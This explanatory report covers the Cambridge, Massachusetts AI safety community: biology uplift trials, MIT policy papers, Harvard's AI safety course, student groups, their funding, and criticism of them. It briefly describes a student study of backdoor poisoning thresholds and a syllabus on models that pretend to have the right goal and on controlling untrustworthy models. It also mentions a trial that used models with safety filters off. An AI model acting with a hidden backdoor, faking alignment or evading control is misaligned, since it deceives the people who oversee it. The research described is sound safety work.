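*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares how novices did on biology tests with AI models and with only the web, a comparison the 2023 studies lacked. Some of its authors work at SecureBio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, slightly better than the experts. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, compared with 31.0% for experts. However, only ten people took the written tests. The models alone also often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices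 didn't know how to use the models well.

A good score on a written test may still be of little help in a laboratory, where people need steady hands and must notice when something looks wrong. Active Site, another Cambridge organization, tested this in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks, without being taught the techniques, on tasks that model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the web, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters turned off.

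In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the web group. The difference is one person, so it doesn't suggest that AI made people worse. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the web group, though this could be chance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 2.6. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

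The trial is much better evidence of practical danger than the test scores are, and its result surprised most of the experts who had made predictions. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial, said the result suggested a lower risk than many had inferred from the tests. But around 40% of participants never showed the models a photograph of their experiment, so more practiced users might have gained more. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists, who have less to learn before they become dangerous. And it used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence of how much newer ones would help. METR wants such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, though METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

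### MIT's policy papers

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing opened in 2019 to connect computing with the university's other fields. In late 2023 MIT released a set of policy papers on AI. Dan Huttenlocher, the college's dean, and Asu Ozdaglar, its deputy dean, wrote the main paper with David Goldston, the director of MIT's Washington office.

They started from the idea that a law regulating something people do should also apply when an AI system does the same thing. A company whose chatbot posed as a doctor and prescribed drugs would have to follow the rules for practicing medicine. Existing agencies would enforce most of these rules, so Congress would not need to create a regulator for all of AI.

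To settle liability, they wanted developers to say in advance what a system was for and where it should not be used. The developer would be responsible if the system failed in its intended use, and a user who ignored clear warnings would be responsible for the result, like someone who sticks a fork in a toaster. When one company builds a product on another's general-purpose model, both might share responsibility. They also proposed independent audits under common standards.

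Gopal and colleagues suggested a much stricter rule for models with public weights, which would make the developer liable for all misuse above a set amount of damage, whatever the user had done. The argument for this is that a terrorist can't pay for the damage a pandemic causes, and only the developer can decide not to release the weights. However, developers might stop releasing weights that are mostly useful to researchers and small companies.

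Congress had not passed a general AI law based on MIT's proposals by the end of 2025. The proposal to rely on existing agencies made the most progress, since they could often act without new legislation. The Food and Drug Administration already reviewed medical devices that use AI. President Joe Biden had also told agencies to use their existing powers on AI in an October 2023 executive order, shortly before MIT's papers came out, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal government still had no general requirement for audits and no rule for dividing liability between developers and users. Many other groups were making similar proposals at the time, so any later policy would be hard to trace to MIT's papers.

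### Harvard's AI program and safety course

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which earlier helped run the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, planned new research for 2025–26 on controls for AI agents, which take actions for a user instead of only answering questions. It also planned new work on measuring qualities of AI systems besides intelligence, on how AI affects human experience, and on tools for looking inside AI systems.

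The center also directs students to the Insight and Interaction Lab at Harvard's engineering school. Its leaders, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, previously led a Google group on how people and AI work together. In one project, the lab trained probes to read a chatbot's guesses about its user's age, gender, education and wealth from the model's activations. A dashboard displayed these guesses and let the user change them to see how the chatbot's answers changed. Chatbots normally give no sign that they have made such guesses, unlike the software in Gender Shades, which showed customers the gender it had assigned to a face.

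In the fall of 2025 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught the university's first course on AI safety. According to the head teaching assistant's account, *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, 274 people filled in the interest form and about 70 took the course, roughly half of them undergraduates. To get in, applicants had to reproduce a published result on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. For the midterm, students recreated one of five papers and added a small variation, such as a different model or dataset.

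The teaching assistant thought this was a good role for universities, because many AI safety papers report that something worked without showing when it stops working. Some of the final projects made useful checks of this kind. One group repeated an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. According to Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025), a small open model named the concept 20% of the time, but the result depended heavily on how the students phrased the question. The model was better at judging how strong the inserted concept was, with up to 70% accuracy.

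Another group studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. They trained 175 copies of a model with different shares of poisoned data and found that the backdoor worked half the time when about 3.6% of the data was poisoned. Near that level, the same training data produced a backdoor in some copies but not in others, so a developer who tested only one copy could miss the problem.

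Barak's job at OpenAI drew some criticism in the comments on the teaching assistant's account. One reader worried that a course so close to OpenAI would dismiss objections to the company's plan to build AI that improves itself. Another thought the connection was acceptable if the instructor told students that many reasonable people consider AI companies irresponsible. Barak's contacts probably helped attract the guest lecturers, whom students often named as a highlight. But students wanted more time to question the guests and more encouragement to challenge disputed claims. A few felt that recording nearly every session discouraged frank discussion.

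## How did a local AI safety community form, who pays for it, and what has it produced?

Students in Cambridge had been running their own AI safety courses for three years when Harvard offered its first in 2025. Their groups grew out of two older communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. Rationalists study how to reason well, and many of them, gathered around the online forum LessWrong, became concerned about AI risk early. Effective altruists try to find and act on the ways to do the most good, and many prioritize AI risk.

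### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, began in 2014 as a volunteer project of local scientists and rationalists. Its founders were Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Krakovna called Tegmark the driving force. Most of the founders were alumni of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and many of the volunteers read LessWrong. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Matt Wage provided seed money.

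The institute held a launch panel at MIT that May, moderated by the actor Alan Alda, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). CSER, a research center in Cambridge, England, was one of several organizations already studying such risks, so the new institute concentrated on outreach, for which it had volunteers and good contacts at Harvard and MIT.

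The Future of Life Institute brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and began giving research grants that year, according to its *Our history*. In 2017 it drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of principles for governing AI. It is probably best known for its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems larger than GPT-4.

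The Future of Life Institute now has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. Its headquarters are in Campbell, California, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article hosted on Longterm Wiki. Tegmark is still at MIT, where he is faculty advisor to the student group MIT AI Alignment, according to the group's *About MAIA*.

### Two student groups

Alexander Davies, a Harvard undergraduate, founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in the spring of 2022. He told The Harvard Crimson that he had started doing machine learning research and come across arguments that increasingly powerful AI might seriously endanger humanity. Other students had already spent a semester on outreach about catastrophic risks, with weekly dinners, reading groups and free copies of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. Davies wrote individually to people who had shown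 interest, and nearly all of them joined.

They met for two hours on Monday evenings. They read printed papers in silence over dinner for about an hour and then discussed them, so everyone had done the reading without having to prepare in advance.

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) started later the same year. In three months that fall, a weekly reading group of about 15 students grew into two large organizations. More than 230 people applied to their introductory course, and about 130 enrolled in its 13 reading groups. Two retreats drew 85 people, including guests from OpenAI and Anthropic. More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week, several of them nearly full time.

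The organizers thought their advertising had worked well. They approached students in advanced mathematics and computer science classes, often through friends, and presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem, with less emphasis on doing good. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic. The Harvard group had an office where members worked and ate together.

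About 60 of the 130 participants were still attending toward the end. More people dropped out at MIT, which the organizers attributed to a late start, the lack of an office and fewer friends taking the course together. Many participants liked the material on interpretability best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. The organizers also started a research program for 20 students so late in the term that most did little research.

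They planned to move the technical material earlier in the course. But one organizer, advising students at another university, saw an advantage in starting with several weeks on safety, because people who only wanted to learn machine learning would leave before the technical part. The material that keeps technical students in the course also attracts people who don't care about safety.

By March 2023 the Harvard group had 35 members from both universities and about 50 other students in its course, The Harvard Crimson reported. It later changed its name to the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) uses the new name in its profile of a member, the chess player Naomi Bashkansky.

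### From the first reading group to research

Most newcomers to MAIA start with its introductory course, which the group calls a fellowship although it is unpaid. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) lists a self-paced introduction to machine learning and then these eight topics:

| Week | Topic | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transformative AI | What drives progress in AI, and how soon it might match people at most tasks |
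| 2 | Outer alignment | What goes wrong when the goal developers specify is not quite the one they intended |
| 3 | Inner alignment | How a model can learn the wrong goal in training, or pretend to have the right one |
| 4 | Threat models | Why systems with very different goals might all seek power; biological and computer attacks; a gradual loss of human influence |
| 5 | Control and oversight | How to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do, and how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors |
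| 6 | Interpretability and evaluations | What happens inside a model, and how to test what it can do and tends to do |
| 7 | Governance and liability | Lawsuits over harm, control of computing power, and US export controls on China |
| 8 | Research and careers | How safety research works and where people do it |

The course still covers interpretability fairly late, in the sixth week. Groups of about ten meet weekly with two facilitators to eat dinner and do the readings, and there is no homework, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*. The course moves online in summer. Anyone can apply, though MIT students get preference.

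The AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs a technical course and a policy course. According to its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, the policy course has drawn students from Harvard's law, business and government schools, and the group has accepted about half of more than 100 applicants. The course covers questions such as how regulators could audit advanced models and whether special hardware could stop irresponsible developers from building dangerous ones.

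People who have finished MAIA's course, or have similar experience, can apply for membership. The application takes about an hour, and the executive board decides each case. Members can use the office at any hour, get free computing power, discuss new research every week and meet visiting researchers. They must live in the Boston area but don't have to be MIT students. Those who need more technical skill can attend a bootcamp between terms, which starts with basic Python and linear algebra and is meant to prepare them to reproduce published papers.

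The two groups also hold weekend workshops together in Essex, a town north of Boston. They run five each academic year, with about 40 participants and 10 guests at each, and a job notice, Teal's *Workshops and Events Lead*, gives a target of eight a year. *Are we cooked?*, a blog post by a Carnegie Mellon student (edwardf8, 2026), describes the March 2026 workshop. On the first day, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people under various conditions, such as different kinds of regulation. The second day's speakers came from AI safety nonprofits and other organizations, and only one was an academic. The student talked with people from 10 in the morning until 5 the next morning.

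### The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

Davies, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin and a fourth organizer founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) in late 2022 to help local students start careers in AI safety. In its founding announcement, CBAI said that students could quickly begin doing valuable work. CBAI is the fiscal sponsor of both student groups, according to Manifund's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, which means it receives and manages grants on their behalf. It also handles some of their administration.

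The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) runs research fellowships in Harvard Square that, unlike the students' introductory courses, are full-time and paid. The spring 2026 program lasted ten weeks, paid $8,000 and had up to 15 places, according to *CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. Fellows also got free housing, weekday meals and up to $10,000 of computing power. Each fellow met for one or two hours a week with a mentor from a university, a company such as Google DeepMind, or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and got more regular help from CBAI's own research managers. Fellows could apply to continue for up to four months, and about half of the first cohort received funding to do so.

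The summer program ran for nine weeks, from June 8 to August 10, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). It paid $10,000, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, and AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* lists 30 places. CBAI planned to double its cohort and quadruple its staff during 2026, according to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*. CBAI's *Program Lead, AIxBio* advertised a salary of $110,000 to $130,000 for someone to run a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity. That fellowship would bring CBAI closer to the work of Kevin Esvelt and SecureBio on chatbots and biological weapons.

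### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving, has recommended most of the known funding. The table combines Open Philanthropy's pages, copies of its records in Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, and *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's giving. Dates marked "probably" are inferred from how the grants refer to one another and to the student groups.

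| Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 | Two grants for machine learning bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge and a student research program | Longterm Wiki |
| Probably March 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and teaching, including support for both student groups | Open Philanthropy |
| After March 2023 | $550,000 | Teaching and outreach for Harvard students | Open Philanthropy |
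| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's running costs and office | Good Ventures |
| Probably 2024 | $78,000 | A workshop for organizers of university AI groups | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably 2024 or 2025 | $1,170,000 | Running costs of AISST and MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | A three-day conference on artificial general intelligence | Longterm Wiki |

These come to about $3.2 million. Members of AISST ran the 2025 conference with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a larger sum for the local effective altruist scene, $7.6 million to lease an office in Harvard Square for five years and refurbish it, according to Longterm Wiki. The money went to the Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed effective altruist projects.

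Tax filings show $3.5 million in grants to CBAI in 2023 and 2024 from only three sources, according to Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2.4 million, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund $976,000 and Good Ventures $152,000. The community foundation manages accounts for other donors, so the original donors can't be identified from its name, and Open Philanthropy may have recommended some of that funding.

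Levin joined Open Philanthropy, CBAI's funder, in June 2023, and CBAI's 2024 filing still listed him as its unpaid secretary, working one hour a week, according to Grantable. This doesn't mean he had a say in the grants.

### Papers and jobs

*AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) reports that members of the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) had released more than 24 papers and policy works since June 1, 2024. Rowan Wang, an undergraduate, worked on a method that interrupts a language model when its activations show signs of harmful output. Because the method reacts to what the model is about to write rather than to the user's prompt, it can also stop tricks that its developers have never seen. Another undergraduate, Oam Patel, contributed to the Harvard research on what chatbots infer about their users.

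Three members tested sparse autoencoders on models that play chess and Othello. Board games are a good test because researchers know the true position and can check whether the autoencoder's features are enough to reconstruct it. Carson Ezell was a first author of a policy paper arguing that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs can't properly judge its safety. Gabe Wu and Nikola Jurković analyzed a survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates, 40% of whom agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

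This is a lot of research for a student group, but the total overstates what the group itself produced. Samuel Marks, a former postdoctoral researcher who by then worked at Anthropic, coauthored five of the papers. Three others were about MRI scans. Several members were doctoral students who would presumably have published anyway, and AISST itself wrote that many members arrive "equipped to contribute". Many undergraduates were one of several authors on projects run elsewhere. Ezell, Chloe Loughridge and Cole Salvador were first or sole authors, so their papers are better evidence of what undergraduates could do.

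MIT AI Alignment reports 43 papers by members and alumni, more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace. MIT's club directory, however, lists 127 members. Part of the gap may be people from outside MIT, whom the group admits, or members who never signed up in the directory.

MAIA's alumni have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI. MAIA doesn't say how many went to each. According to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety*, the initiative's first summer fellows published a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had papers accepted at ICLR, another leading conference. Some of the fellows joined Redwood or Goodfire, an interpretability company. All this information comes from the organizations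 themselves, mostly from pages meant to attract applicants.

Nobody knows what these people would have done otherwise. In 2022 the Harvard group reported that nearly all its members were seriously considering careers in AI safety, but it had admitted only people who were already considering one. Participants at the first retreats said they had become much more likely to work in the field. That is better evidence of an effect, though people often change their plans after an exciting weekend. AISST could learn more by comparing the later careers of people it accepted for its policy course with those of people it turned away, adjusting for earlier experience.

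### Criticism

Some critics think the community concentrates too much on one kind of danger. In 2014 a LessWrong reader told Krakovna that four closely connected organizations working on existential risk should debate each other's conclusions. Krakovna asked what the reader expected them to disagree about. In 2026 edwardf8, a student, complained that people at the Essex workshop focused on extinction from superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The student worried that this focus could hide dangers on nearly the same scale from less capable AI that becomes part of everyday life.

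The groups are at least open about their views. MAIA calls itself a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI". Its course also covers liability and the gradual loss of human influence, but none of its eight topics is bias or surveillance, the subjects of Gender Shades and the city's ordinance. Opinions at the workshop varied more than the Carnegie Mellon student expected. Many people who expected superintelligence within a few years sympathized with the student's wish for strict regulation, though some seemed to think it unrealistic.

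*Questioning Dangerous Technologies at MIT* (Marx, 2026) reports that since the start of 2026, some students who prefer protest have organized through MIT Radius, an ethics program that former Manhattan Project physicists started during the Vietnam War. At its fall kickoff, a doctoral student, Alice Cai, asked who was scared about AI safety, and all of the roughly fifty students raised their hands. Radius's director, Nicholas Collura, remembered a symposium three years earlier where hardly any of a hundred students and researchers raised a hand when asked about their concerns. The two audiences came for different reasons, so the difference in responses is weak evidence that opinion at MIT has changed.

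A second criticism is that the groups send talented people to the companies whose products worry them. The founders of the Harvard group themselves acknowledged in 2022 that they might introduce students to AI who would later help build harmful systems. They tried to reduce this risk by offering machine learning training only to people who had completed a safety course.

The Carnegie Mellon student arrived at the workshop "very anti-company" and doubted that working inside one would do much good. By the first night, the student thought that working at OpenAI might not be wrong for someone with good intentions. Other participants questioned the student's plan to go into academia because they expected AI to automate most research within a few years. People from the companies said they also saw AI as a threat to humanity's survival and believed they could do the most about it from inside. Eric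 Gan of Redwood Research advised criticizing the companies but not the people who work there.

Whether the companies' employees are right depends on how much influence safety researchers have on what their employers build and release. The groups' lists of employers can't help settle this because they don't show which alumni work on safety and which make the models more capable.
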